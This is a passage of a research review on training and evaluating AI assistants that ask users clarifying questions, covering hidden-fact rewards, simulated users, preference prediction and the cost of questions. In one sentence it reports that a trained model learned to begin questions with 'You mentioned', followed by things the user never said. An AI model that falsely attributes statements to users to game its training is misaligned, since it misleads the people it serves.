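Pranav M R and colleagues use a more direct reward, the share of deliberately hidden facts that the assistant recovers. This requires a complete description of what the user wants, but no ideal reply and no rating of the conversation. The method turns the set-up described earlier, with withheld details and a simulated user, into training:

1. A language model splits a human-written description of a photograph into at least 20 facts, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the caution sign weathered?"
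2. The system hides up to 15 facts, picking important ones more often, and turns the rest into a request.
3. The assistant asks one question for each hidden fact. The simulated user expresses no preference where the full description is silent.
4. The assistant writes a new description of the image, filling in important details it still doesn't know with its best guesses.
5. A judge checks whether the new description states each hidden fact.

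With $k$ hidden facts in the set $\mathcal{H}$, the reward for a description $y$ is

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \chi_i(y)$$

where $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if the description states fact $i$ and 0 otherwise. It is the earlier utility formula with equal weights, applied only to what the request left out. The reward depends on the text, so training does not require generating any images. The assistant is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite does the other jobs.

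### A case with five hidden facts

One test photograph shows a yellow caution sign on a tall pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. Suppose the request mentions all of these but leaves out five facts: the sign shows a horse and buggy, they face right, the sign is weathered, the sky is blue, and there is a tree.

In one attempt, the assistant asks what is on the sign, which way it faces, whether it looks new, what the sky is like and what species the birds are. The first four answers each reveal a hidden fact, but the user has no preference about the birds. The description leaves out the tree, so the reward is 4/5.

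In another attempt, the assistant asks about the camera lens, the mood, the material of the pole, the season and the birds. None of the answers reveals a hidden fact, but the assistant still scores 0.2 by guessing that the sky is blue.

Training compares attempts at the same request, as DanceGRPO does with images. The advantage of attempt $j$ is its reward minus the average reward of all $g$ attempts:

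$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{g}\sum_{m=1}^{g} r_m$$

With two more attempts that recover three and two facts, the average is 0.5:

| Attempt | Facts recovered | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Second | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Third | 3 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The update makes the assistant's words in the first and third attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely. If all four descriptions include a blue sky, this adds 0.2 to every reward and to the average, so the advantages don't change. Asking about something the assistant would have guessed anyway therefore doesn't raise an attempt's advantage. Comparing each reward with the average also prevents an easy request from making poor questions look good.

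The method gives every question in an attempt the same credit. The pointless question about the birds gets as much credit for the first attempt's high reward as the question about the sign. Useful questions gain an advantage only because they appear more often in the better attempts, which is one reason to use many attempts. Pranav M R and colleagues used 32 per request.

### Patient and impatient simulated users

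The researchers trained one version of the assistant with patient users, who answered every question, and another with impatient users, who could stop early. For a limit of $B$ questions, the probability that an impatient user answers at most $b$ is

$$P(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

With a limit of five questions, 9% of users stop after one answer, 28% answer all five, and the average is about 3.5 answers. The user's patience was the same in all 32 attempts at a request, so no attempt benefited from a more patient user. The researchers expected impatience to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first.

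They tested both versions and the untrained model on 78 new images. The table gives the share of hidden facts recovered, rounded to whole percentages:

| Test | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 15% | 14% | 18% |
| One question per hidden fact, patient user | 28% | 78% | 76% |
| One question per hidden fact, impatient user | 28% | 69% | 66% |
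| Assistant decides when to stop, patient user | 12% | 70% | 63% |
| Assistant decides when to stop, impatient user | 13% | 62% | 58% |

In tests with patient users and a fixed number of questions, training with patient users raised recovery of the hidden facts from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the same training made almost no difference (14.8% before, 13.6% after). The assistant had therefore learned to get more from the conversation, not to guess better. The version trained with impatient users guessed slightly better, perhaps because it wrote much longer descriptions. The judge checks only the hidden facts, so extra wrong guesses don't lower the score.

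The researchers' audit found that 31% of the simulated user's answers to the patient-trained assistant revealed two or more hidden facts, despite instructions to reveal only one at a time. The simulated user volunteered almost none of these facts unprompted, but real users may reveal less per question.

Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar with customer-service and booking agents in *Not Every User Says It All*. They made simulated users less informative by replacing some of their sentences with "[inaudible]". Agents trained with these users under standard reinforcement learning served them no better than agents trained with fully informative users, allowing for ordinary variation between runs. A prompt that made agents ask five times as often after a missing sentence also barely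 changed their success. Missing sentences are a different problem from users who stop answering, but both results suggest that practice with difficult users does not automatically prepare a model for them.

### Learning when to stop

The trained assistants asked too few questions when they could decide when to stop. The test images had 8.6 hidden facts on average, and the assistant could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden facts. With patient users, the patient-trained version asked about 6.7 questions and the impatient-trained version about 3.8. Across both kinds of user, recovery was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when the assistants asked one question per hidden fact.

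This is probably because the number of questions was fixed throughout training, so the assistant never learned from the reward when to stop. The untrained model did even worse. It rarely asked anything when it had the choice, and it recovered about as much as it did by guessing.

A model trained to decide when to ask can still learn to ask too few questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a model to work out which item in a shop a customer meant. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and each question deducted 0.1. Their first method also compared attempts within a group and gave every turn in an attempt the same credit. In one of five training runs, the model learned to answer after a single question on 84% of the cases that needed at least two.

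A separate component that only chose between asking and answering did better. It stopped at the right time with the right item in 85% of cases that needed two questions, compared with 66% for the group method. But it had a list of the items still possible, which an image request doesn't provide, and it nearly always followed the rule of asking while more than one item remained.

Bao and colleagues also improved results by crediting individual turns. Their agent keeps a note of what the task needs and what is missing, and training compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. On a booking benchmark with less informative users, the method raised a small model's success rate from 72.0% to 76.8%.

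Models can also ask too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes each turn, gave the reasoning model K2-Think V2 a strongly negative score despite its relatively high success rate, because it took too many turns.

### The study with real users

Pranav M R and colleagues then compared the patient-trained assistant with the untrained one in a preregistered study. Each of the 76 participants completed three rounds with each assistant in random order, for a total of 456 rounds. In each round, they wrote a prompt for the photograph on screen and then answered up to 15 questions. They could stop at any time, so the study did not test the assistants' own decisions about when to stop. The researchers lowered the planned minimum session length from 30 minutes to 25, which affected three participants.

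| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in image similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row shows how much closer the final image was to the target than an image generated from the participant's first prompt, on an automatic similarity measure with a maximum of 1. Questions brought the image closer with both assistants, and the average gain was nearly twice as large with the trained one. But the gains are small in absolute terms, and the study does not establish whether people would notice the difference.

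Scores improved with both assistants on three of the four comparisons between texts and images. On the fourth, the final description matched the photograph slightly less well than the participant's own prompt, although the drop was smaller with the trained assistant. The researchers suggest that this measure may be sensitive to the length and detail of the description.

The trained assistant's advantage was clearest when participants answered three to five questions. There was no significant difference when they answered one question or none, which again suggests that the benefit came from the conversation.

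The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and participants' answers about 17 words longer, after adjustment for the number of questions and the target image. The assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more open-ended ones, such as what the background should include. Participants responded with fuller descriptions, so each exchange required more reading and writing. The reward did not penalize this added length.

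Participants saved time entirely because they answered fewer questions. Rounds lasted about 46 seconds longer for each additional answer, and rounds with the same number of answers took about as long with either assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they felt they had communicated enough. Longer questions may also have tired them sooner. Participants saw neither the assistant's description nor an image until the round was over, so they had little basis for judging whether the assistant had enough information.

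### Limits of the evidence

The untrained Qwen3-8B is a weak baseline, so the study shows that training improved this model, but not that training is the best way to get useful answers. A fixed form asking for the background, foreground and lighting might get similar descriptions, and a much stronger model might ask good questions with only a prompt. The researchers tested neither, and trained only one small model on one kind of task.

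The questions were also unusually easy to answer because participants could see the target photograph. A participant who was asked about the background could look at it and describe it. Someone with only a rough idea for a poster may not know what the background should be. They may also change their mind or want to leave the choice to the generator, and the task didn't allow either.

Similarity to a target image is a limited measure of user satisfaction. At the end of the study, participants saw all six targets beside their own results, but the researchers asked only for optional comments. Having participants rate each image would have shown whether the extra similarity mattered to them.

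The training reward has a related weakness, because it counts every hidden fact equally. A missing horse and buggy lowers the reward no more than a missing tree, although the horse and buggy are the point of the sign. The researchers recalculated the simulated results with importance weights and got the same ranking of the assistants. Those weights came from a language model's estimate of how much each fact would change the picture, so they don't measure how much each fact would matter to a user.

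## Does asking beat a good guess from population data?

The studies of trained questioners mostly compared one questioner with another, so they don't settle whether asking beats a good guess about what most people want, which requires nothing from the user. Text is convenient for testing this because researchers can write down all of a simulated user's preferences and check how well a reply satisfies them.

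### PrefDisco

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can discover how a particular user wants a problem explained. The problems themselves are clear, but when two people ask the same medical question, one may want plain language and reassurance while the other wants clinical terms.

The researchers took problems from ten existing tests, covering mathematics, logic, science, medicine and social reasoning, and paired them with 100 invented personas. For each pairing, language models decided which preferences mattered to that persona and how much. Each of 21 models then answered under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the problem. In the second, its instructions told it to find out the user's preferences, and it could question a simulated user for up to five turns. In the third, it received the full list of preferences. A language model judged how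 well each reply matched them, giving a score $S$ for each condition. The benchmark reports

$$100 \times \frac{S_{\text{asked}} - S_{\text{generic}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{generic}}}$$

A result of 100 means that the reply after questions suited the user as well as the fully informed reply. A negative result means that a generic reply would have suited the user better. For example, if the generic reply scores 3.0, the fully informed reply 4.5 and the reply after questions 2.7, the result is −20.

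Of the 210 combinations of model and test, 61 (29%) had negative results. OpenAI's o3 scored −50.4 on logic puzzles. Twelve of the negative results were within three points of zero and may be due to chance. The best results were modest. The highest score was 40.3, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, which means asking achieved less than half of what full knowledge would have.

The models asked very few questions, an average of 1.42 or 1.48 (the paper gives both figures). Models that asked more tended to match users better (a correlation of 0.445). But when the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, asking improved the match in social reasoning and worsened it in mathematics and science.

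Personalising also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of problems when they had no information about the user, 61.8% when they had the full list of preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask. About two-thirds of the loss occurred even when the models didn't have to ask.

### Newer models

All 21 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The newest belong to the o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 generation, so the 29% figure may not hold for current models.

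Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, ran a related test on later models. They took real requests to a commercial assistant, removed the purpose and many of the details, and counted how often each model asked a question before answering. GPT-5.4 asked one for 10.8% of these vague requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 3.6%. The instructions did not tell these models to ask, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from PrefDisco.

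A prompt that encouraged questions raised the share of vague requests on which the open model Qwen3.5-27B asked questions from 2.0% to 47.2%, but the model also asked about 42.8% of complete requests. Training worked much better. The trained model asked about 91.2% of vague requests and 5.2% of complete ones. Its answers also covered more of what users wanted, with scores on vague requests rising from 0.38 to 0.67 out of 1. Scores on complete requests rose too, from 0.58 to 0.74, although the model rarely asked questions about them. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the model writing better answers, not from information it gained by asking.

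Asking many questions doesn't guarantee learning much, either. In a shopping test from *Beyond expert users* (2026), no model recovered more than 54% of the user's preferences, even with the full number of turns. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already clearly said.

### Predicting preferences the system never asked about

None of these tests compares asking with guessing from population data. Bose and colleagues made that comparison with CAPE, their system that asks a new user five questions and predicts the remaining preferences. They used four of PrefDisco's ten tests, each with 100 problems and 50 simulated users per problem. CAPE considers 15 possible preferences for each problem, such as humour or formal definitions, and a user typically cares about two to four of them.

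Before it meets a new user, CAPE studies the complete profiles of other users. For each preference $c$, it fits a linear regression:

$$v_c = \beta_c^\top z + \epsilon$$

Here $v_c$ is the user's preferred level from 1 to 5, $z$ records the user's answers so far, $\beta_c$ contains the learned weights, and $\epsilon$ is random error. The whole model has about 12,000 parameters, while the language models Bose and colleagues tested against it have eight billion.

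A user's answer about one preference can improve the prediction of another that the system hasn't asked about. Suppose preferences for formal definitions and precise language both average 3, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If a new user gives formal definitions a 5, the best prediction for precise language rises from 3 to 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2, and the variance around it falls from 1 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

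CAPE can use the same arithmetic to choose which question to ask. If formal definitions also have a correlation of 0.5 with citations, asking about them removes 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 from the combined variance of the other two preferences. If diagrams have a correlation of 0.1 with each of those two, asking about diagrams would remove only 0.02. One version of CAPE asks the question that removes the most variance, and another asks about the most uncertain preference. The researchers chose among these versions and randomised variants of them separately for each test.

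In one example, users ask why somebody might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks whether they want a conversational tone. One user strongly wants it, so CAPE next asks about humour, while another strongly rejects it and is asked about formal definitions. After five answers, CAPE predicts each user's whole preference profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the reply.

### Five questions against none

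The table shows the share of the available gain that each method achieved. A generic reply counts as 0%, and a reply written with full knowledge of the user's preferences counts as 100%.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted questioning | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% |
| CollabLLM | 20.3% | 26.4% | 24.8% | 20.0% | 22.9% |
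| Reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 68.5% |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

A good guess from population data beat prompted questioning by about 50 points on average. CAPE beat the guess by about 5 points on average (range 4.2 to 5.8), roughly a fifth of the remaining possible gain.

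Prompted questioning did badly partly because it wasted most of its questions. If a user cares about three of 15 preferences and the system picks five at random to ask about, it finds one of the three on average. The prompted model then output only the preferences the user had mentioned, whereas the population average supplies a value for every preference.

Reinforcement learning used the same profiles as CAPE, but only through the score of the final reply, which doesn't show which questions were useful. In mathematics, the trained model asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers. It did slightly better than the population average in mathematics and worse in the other three areas.

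Bose and colleagues also removed the learned correlations from CAPE, so that each answer changed only the preference it addressed. Results then stayed close to the population average and improved very slowly with more questions. With the correlations restored, five randomly chosen questions closed 21% of the gap between the population average and full knowledge, and five well-chosen ones closed 24%. On the judge's five-point scale, the best method of choosing questions beat random choice by only 0.01 in each area, no more than the normal variation between runs.

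So CAPE's advantage comes mostly from what it infers from each answer, and it uses population data to make those inferences. Without the profiles of other users, the same five answers would have been of little use.

### How fair the comparison is

The population average and CAPE learned from the same profiles, so the five-point gap between them is a reasonable measure of what the questions added. The 50-point lead over prompted questioning is much less informative. The prompted model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and it had descriptions of the possible preferences but no data on how common they were. A current model would probably ask better questions and make better guesses about the preferences it didn't ask about.

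This population average also contains more information than a population preference score. It has a separate value for each named preference, such as a 4 for worked examples and a 2 for technical terms, and GPT-4.1 can read these before writing. A reward model only scores finished outputs. So we can't conclude from the table that steering with an ordinary reward model would achieve three-quarters of the available gain.

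The simulated users are another weakness. Language models generated the personas and their preferences, so the correlations may be tidier than in real people. A model that generates a meticulous violin maker will probably give him tastes that seem to suit one. This would help CAPE, and it might also make the population average look better than it would with real users. GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged the replies.

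Human checks of the benchmark were limited. Li, Bose and colleagues asked three annotators which preferences were relevant in 20 scenarios. The benchmark's labels matched the majority answer 61.5% of the time. Guessing would match about 50% of the time, because half of the preferences on each list were supposed to be irrelevant.

The simulated users in the main experiment gave short, direct answers. When Bose and colleagues trained a model with simulated users who were more talkative, it learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned", followed by things the user had never mentioned. The simulated users didn't object, but real users might well have.

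### A check with real people

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question in *PRISM-X* with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. The researchers used those ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a separate representation of each person. Participants then talked to both versions, the original model, and a model given a written profile of the participant, without knowing which was which.

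On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled version 4.33 points above the original and the personalised version 5.78 points above it. Pooled preferences produced three-quarters of the personalised version's improvement. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the rankings participants gave after their conversations.

Neither version asked users about their preferences, so this is not a direct test of CAPE. But it does show that real people got most of the benefit from pooled data and a little more from information about the individual. The result fits PAMELA, where 15 ratings from a new user did not improve predictions on average.

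Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users reproduced the broad ranking of the four models, but picked the same favourite as their human counterpart only 32% to 40% of the time. Agreement by chance would be 25%, and people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When the simulated users judged the human participants' conversations, they put the pooled version ahead of the personalised one, reversing the human participants' order for the top two. Simulation may be good enough to establish the large differences in CAPE's table, but it is less reliable for a gap of five points.

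### Coding agents with missing requirements

In programming, a wrong guess can make the result fail. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 real reports of software problems, removing details such as error messages. Coding agents then worked from the short report alone, from the short report plus answers from a simulated user, or from the full report. Every model solved more problems when it asked than when it guessed, and more still with the full report. When it asked questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full report. The researchers had to make asking compulsory because the models rarely did it otherwise.

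Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested newer models on larger jobs. They built 100 tasks from real commissions on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and some files, and could question a simulated client before starting work. The client knew the full requirements, and another model checked its answers. The researchers compared guessing, asking and full information with two models:

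| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna: requirements met | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 37.5% | 5% | 36.0% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 82.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
| Full requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 71% | 91.1% |

Asking closed 62% of the gap in tasks passed for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. A task passes only if the software meets all of its roughly five requirements, so one wrong guess fails the task. Guessing does less badly when each requirement is scored separately, and by that measure asking closed 81% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 76% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

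When agents didn't ask questions, some of their programs may have failed for reasons that would matter little to a client. The automatic tests require the program to start in a certain way and produce output in a certain format, and agents often had to learn these details from the client. An agent that guessed a different but sensible format could fail the tests even if a real client would have accepted its program. The client was also unusually well informed and always available.

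Even with such a client, the agents stopped asking too early. Across nine models, the typical conversation ended with only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements fully disclosed. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks. Two others passed more than that when given the full requirements, but both did worse when they had to ask.

### Predictable tastes and private facts

Population data substituted well for asking in CAPE's experiments, but guessing did so very poorly in SWE-Clar. The scoring explains some of this difference, and the guessing agents had no data on similar clients. The kind of information missing also differed, because the preferences in CAPE were tastes that many people share and that go together in predictable ways, whereas a client's requirements include private facts that depend on the client's circumstances and can't be inferred from other people's choices.

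Suppose a system must fill in a missing detail $\theta$ for a request $x$ without asking. Even with unlimited data about other users, the highest probability of being right is

$$\max_\theta P(\theta \mid x)$$

The best guess from population data is the most common answer, so it is right only for the share of users who want that answer. If 70% of people who request a harbour picture want a watercolour, always producing a watercolour is right 70% of the time. If the most common name on birthday cards appears on 1% of them, guessing that name is right 1% of the time. Collecting more data makes the estimates of these percentages more precise but doesn't make the guess right more often. Neither does training a larger reward model on the same kind of data.

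Knowing more about a user can raise the limit on how well a system guesses their tastes. CAPE, for example, uses an answer about formal definitions to update its prediction of the user's preference for precise language. But a parent's taste in colour or humour has almost no correlation with their child's name, so knowing those tastes leaves the system about as uncertain about the name as before.

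Many details fall between these extremes. In one SWE-Clar task, a search that found no matches had to return an empty list instead of an error. GPT-5.6 Luna left this out when the researchers asked it to describe the requirements, but its program handled the case correctly, perhaps because returning an empty list is common practice. A business's refund policy is harder to guess. Many businesses refund cancelled bookings, but the required notice and the exceptions vary. For images, automatic rewriting achieved much of APE's gain for room interiors and none of it for paintings, which suggests that the missing details of a room are easier to predict than those of a painting.

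An assistant doesn't always need to ask for a private fact, because the user may already have supplied it somewhere else. Vijayvargiya and colleagues distinguish the behaviour a user expects from the location of the files to change, which an agent can find by searching the code. Claude Sonnet 4 searched first and asked roughly four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six and obtained only slightly more information, partly because it asked for things it could have looked up. Similarly, an assistant with permission to read a parent's calendar might find the name for the birthday card there.

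Population data can still help a system detect that a private fact is missing. Most birthday cards include a name and most booking systems need a cancellation rule, so a model that has learned this from other people's requests can ask for those details when a user leaves them out.

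## What questions cost the user and when to ask them

For details that a system could reasonably guess, whether to ask depends partly on what the question costs the user.

### Time, effort and interruption

The time a question takes includes reading it, thinking, answering and waiting for the system to continue. Suppose one system asks what the background, lighting and mood should be, and the user spends 10 seconds thinking and 50 seconds typing, for a total of 60. Another system asks about each of the three separately, with four pictures to choose from, and each choice takes 5 seconds, for a total of 15. But if the second system takes 20 seconds to generate each set of pictures, its total rises to 75 seconds, most of it waiting.

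Questions also differ in length. In the 76-person study by Pranav M R and colleagues, each question-and-answer pair was about 95 words long with the trained assistant and 40 with the untrained one.

A question that takes little time to read can still take mental effort to answer. If an agent asks whether a picture should use one-point perspective, a user who doesn't know the term has to look it up. A question about something the user hasn't decided forces them to decide. Venkatakrishnan (2026) distinguishes the effort of answering an agent's questions from how often the agent asks them, and points out that designers may limit either one to avoid interrupting people.

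How much a question disrupts the user and the work depends on when it is asked. At the start of a task, the user is already focused on it. If a coding agent stops halfway through while the user is in a meeting, a question that takes ten seconds to answer can hold up the work for an hour. Asking everything at the start avoids this delay, but some questions only come up during the work.

Users can also give up. If each question drives away 5% of the users who remain, five questions lose 23% of them and ten lose 40%. Experiments tend to underestimate this loss because participants are paid to finish. A system can reduce it by letting users stop answering at any point and still get a result.

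### Yes-or-no, multiple-choice and free-text questions

| Format | Most it can reveal | Effort for the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | Little to read, one click | May take many rounds |
| Multiple choice | 2 bits with four options, 3 bits with eight | More to read or look at, one click | The right answer may be missing |
| Free text | No fixed limit | Finding the words and typing them | The answer may be vague or easy to misread |

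If a user is equally likely to want any of eight styles, a system can find the right one with three yes-or-no questions or a single question with eight options. Eight options are easy to scan as small pictures but tedious to hear from a voice assistant. For private facts, typing is usually easiest. Finding one name among 1,000 equally likely ones takes about ten yes-or-no questions, but the user could type it in a few seconds.

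*Agentic Model Predictive Questioning Control in Visual Design* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes A-MPQC, a system for designing webpages and advertising banners that considers both the content and the format of each question. Using an idea from engineering called model predictive control, it plans a series of questions, asks one, and then revises the rest according to whether the user answers or refuses. Its reward is higher for formats that take less effort, such as yes-or-no questions. If a user refused to describe the mood of a banner, for example, the system could ask whether the banner should be playful.

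Without extra training, A-MPQC produced designs closer to the intended ones, with less estimated effort from the user, than systems that used only multiple-choice or only open-ended questions. However, a language model played the users and estimated their effort, so the experiments don't show that real people would find the questions less tiring, and some people would rather type one sentence than reject six suggestions.

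A user's refusal to answer is also hard to interpret. The question may have been irrelevant or too difficult, or the user may not care about the answer. An easier format helps only if the question was too difficult.

### Less checking afterwards

Questions can also change how carefully people read the result. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or arranging a group dinner. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers.

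These participants generally didn't think answering took much extra effort, rating it 2.8 on a seven-point scale. They were somewhat more satisfied with the assistant than the other group was (5.3 against 4.9) and felt it understood their requirements better. They spent 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 in the other group, and about 20 seconds less deciding what to change. The time saved may have made up for the time they spent answering.

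But two of each participant's three responses contained a planted error. For example, the assistant might respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive, when the instructions allowed one week. The table shows how often participants accepted a response without changes:

| Response | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
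| Contains an error | 39% | 52% |

Acceptance rose by a similar amount for good and bad responses, so the questions did not make people better at telling them apart. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of flawed responses when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

The questions may have made people feel that those parts were settled, or the responses may have seemed more trustworthy because they matched people's stated preferences. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The decisions were hypothetical, so people might check more carefully before buying a real lock.

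### A model of when to ask

Park and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to work out when a question is worth asking. The generated output has $n$ features, each with two possible values, and users fall into two groups with opposite tastes. In a travel plan, one group might typically prefer museums and the other cafés. For each feature, a user has the other group's preference with probability $p$, independently of their other preferences.

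The system knows the sizes of the groups and the value of $p$, but not which group the user belongs to. It can ask about $k$ individual features, and it guesses the rest. If $B$ of the guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

$$U = n - k - B$$

A question therefore burdens the user as much as a wrong feature does. A question that settles only one feature can't be worth this burden on average, because the best guess would be wrong at most half the time. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer also improves the guesses about other features.

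Suppose there are ten features, 10% noise and two groups of equal size. Without asking anything, the system gets half the features right on average, so mean utility is 5. If it asks about one feature, it can assume that the user belongs to the group that typically gives that answer. This is correct 90% of the time. The probability that any remaining guess is wrong is then

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

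The system makes nine guesses and gets 1.62 of them wrong on average, so mean utility rises to 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38.

A second question lowers mean utility to 6.56. If the two answers agree, the system keeps its conclusion, and if they conflict, it can do no better than guess at random. It still identifies the right group 90% of the time, so the second answer doesn't improve its accuracy. More noise also makes the first question less useful, and once $p$ reaches one third, asking it no longer raises mean utility.

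### When one group is much larger

Now suppose 90% of users belong to one group. If the system doesn't ask users what they want, it gives everyone what the majority typically likes. Users in the majority get 9 on average, users in the minority get 1, and the overall mean is 8.2.

If the system asks one question and gets the majority's typical answer, the user almost certainly belongs to the majority. The other answer is a tie. Majority members with an unusual preference make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of all users, and minority members with their group's usual preference make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. What happens next depends on how the system breaks the tie:

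| Policy | Majority | Minority | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| One question, tie goes to the minority | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| One question, tie goes to the majority | 8.1 | 0.9 | 7.38 |

Breaking the tie towards the minority makes the two groups equally well off. It raises the minority's utility by 6.38 and lowers the majority's by 1.62, but the majority is nine times as large, so mean utility falls. Breaking the tie towards the majority makes everyone worse off than if the system had asked nothing, because users have to answer a question that doesn't change the rest of the plan.

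A system that maximises mean utility would therefore not ask, and the minority would keep getting poor results. With these numbers, though, one question raises the mean if the majority is smaller than about 80% of users. With a 90/10 split, it raises the mean only if the effort of answering reduces utility by less than 0.18 of a feature. A single click might meet that condition, but writing a paragraph would not.

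### A test with sushi preferences

Park and colleagues also tested how the best number of questions depends on the importance of equality. They measured welfare by averaging

$$\frac{U^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

across users. When $\gamma$ is 0, this is simply mean utility. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to users with low utility.

The data were rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. The researchers counted each person's top two as favourites and the other eight as non-favourites. A decision tree determined which kinds to ask about, and the system filled in the most likely value for each of the rest. Each question cost 0.3 instead of 1.

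Mean utility was highest with four questions. The best number was nine when $\gamma$ was 5, and all ten when $\gamma$ was 10. With all ten, every user gets a utility of 10 − 3 = 7.

The test supports the general point that the best number of questions depends on how much a designer cares about equality. The exact numbers are less meaningful because of how the researchers scored the guesses. Everyone has exactly two favourites, so a system that asked nothing and marked all ten kinds as non-favourites would be wrong twice for every user. Everyone would score 8, which is as equal as asking all ten questions and better for each person. The system in the test never did this because it always filled in the most likely values. Marking every kind as a non-favourite would also be useless for ordering sushi, which suggests that counting correct guesses is a poor measure of utility here.

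### Why fairness can mean fewer questions

Caring more about equality doesn't always justify asking more questions. In the original model, where each question lowers a user's utility by 1, asking about all ten features leaves every user with a utility of 0. The result matches everyone's preferences exactly, but the effort of answering cancels out the benefit. Asking about every feature looked good in the sushi test because each question lowered utility by less.

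Park and colleagues found that as aversion to inequality ($\gamma$) increases, the best number of questions can rise and then fall to zero. When the aversion is very strong, the number of users with a utility of 0 matters most. A user's utility is 0 when every guess about them is wrong. A system can reduce this risk without asking anything by mixing the two groups' tastes, for example by planning some museums and some cafés.

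In the example with equal groups, matching five features to each group leaves about 6 users in a million with every feature wrong. If the system asks one question first, it has only nine guesses left, and even the best mixture gets all nine wrong for about 12 users in a million. The question raises mean utility considerably but doubles the risk of the worst outcome.

Few designers would reject a useful question for the sake of six people in a million. A more practical problem is that the model treats questions as equally hard for every user to answer, when they may be harder for someone who uses a screen reader or is writing in a second language. If people with minority tastes also find the questions harder, asking will help them less than the model predicts.

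### Do people find the questions annoying?

In the model, a question's only benefit is the information it gives the system. Kim, Xia and colleagues studied whether questions also help users think in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026). They worked with generated interfaces, small interactive pages that a generative model creates for a particular task, such as planning an event.

Ten people first looked at some finished interfaces and, when asked what they would change, requested 332 changes. They said they often wouldn't have asked for changes unprompted, because a polished page looked final or they feared that a small request would alter everything else.

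The researchers then built Ditto, a system that puts questions in the interfaces it generates. It can ask before generating, show a rough sketch, offer alternatives for part of the page or leave a space for the user to fill in. Twelve people each used it for three tasks: learning about a topic, writing and planning. They acted on 139 of the 330 prompts they saw, or 42%.

On average, people were glad to see the prompts they rated, including ones they did not act on:

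| Average rating out of 5 | Acted on | Not acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Glad rather than annoyed | 3.98 | 3.97 |
| Useful | 4.02 | 3.92 |

Some participants said that seeing an alternative they didn't use confirmed that they liked the original or made them think of other possibilities. A system that treats every ignored question as a failure would fail to count these benefits.

The prompts also gave people new ideas. Participants said 63% of the preferences they rated came from seeing the prompt, while the rest were already on their minds. One participant said without the alternatives they "would probably have been satisfied and just used it". It is hard to say whether such a user has discovered something they wanted or just has more to decide. The study measured how people felt about the prompts and the finished pages, but not whether the changes helped them do the task.

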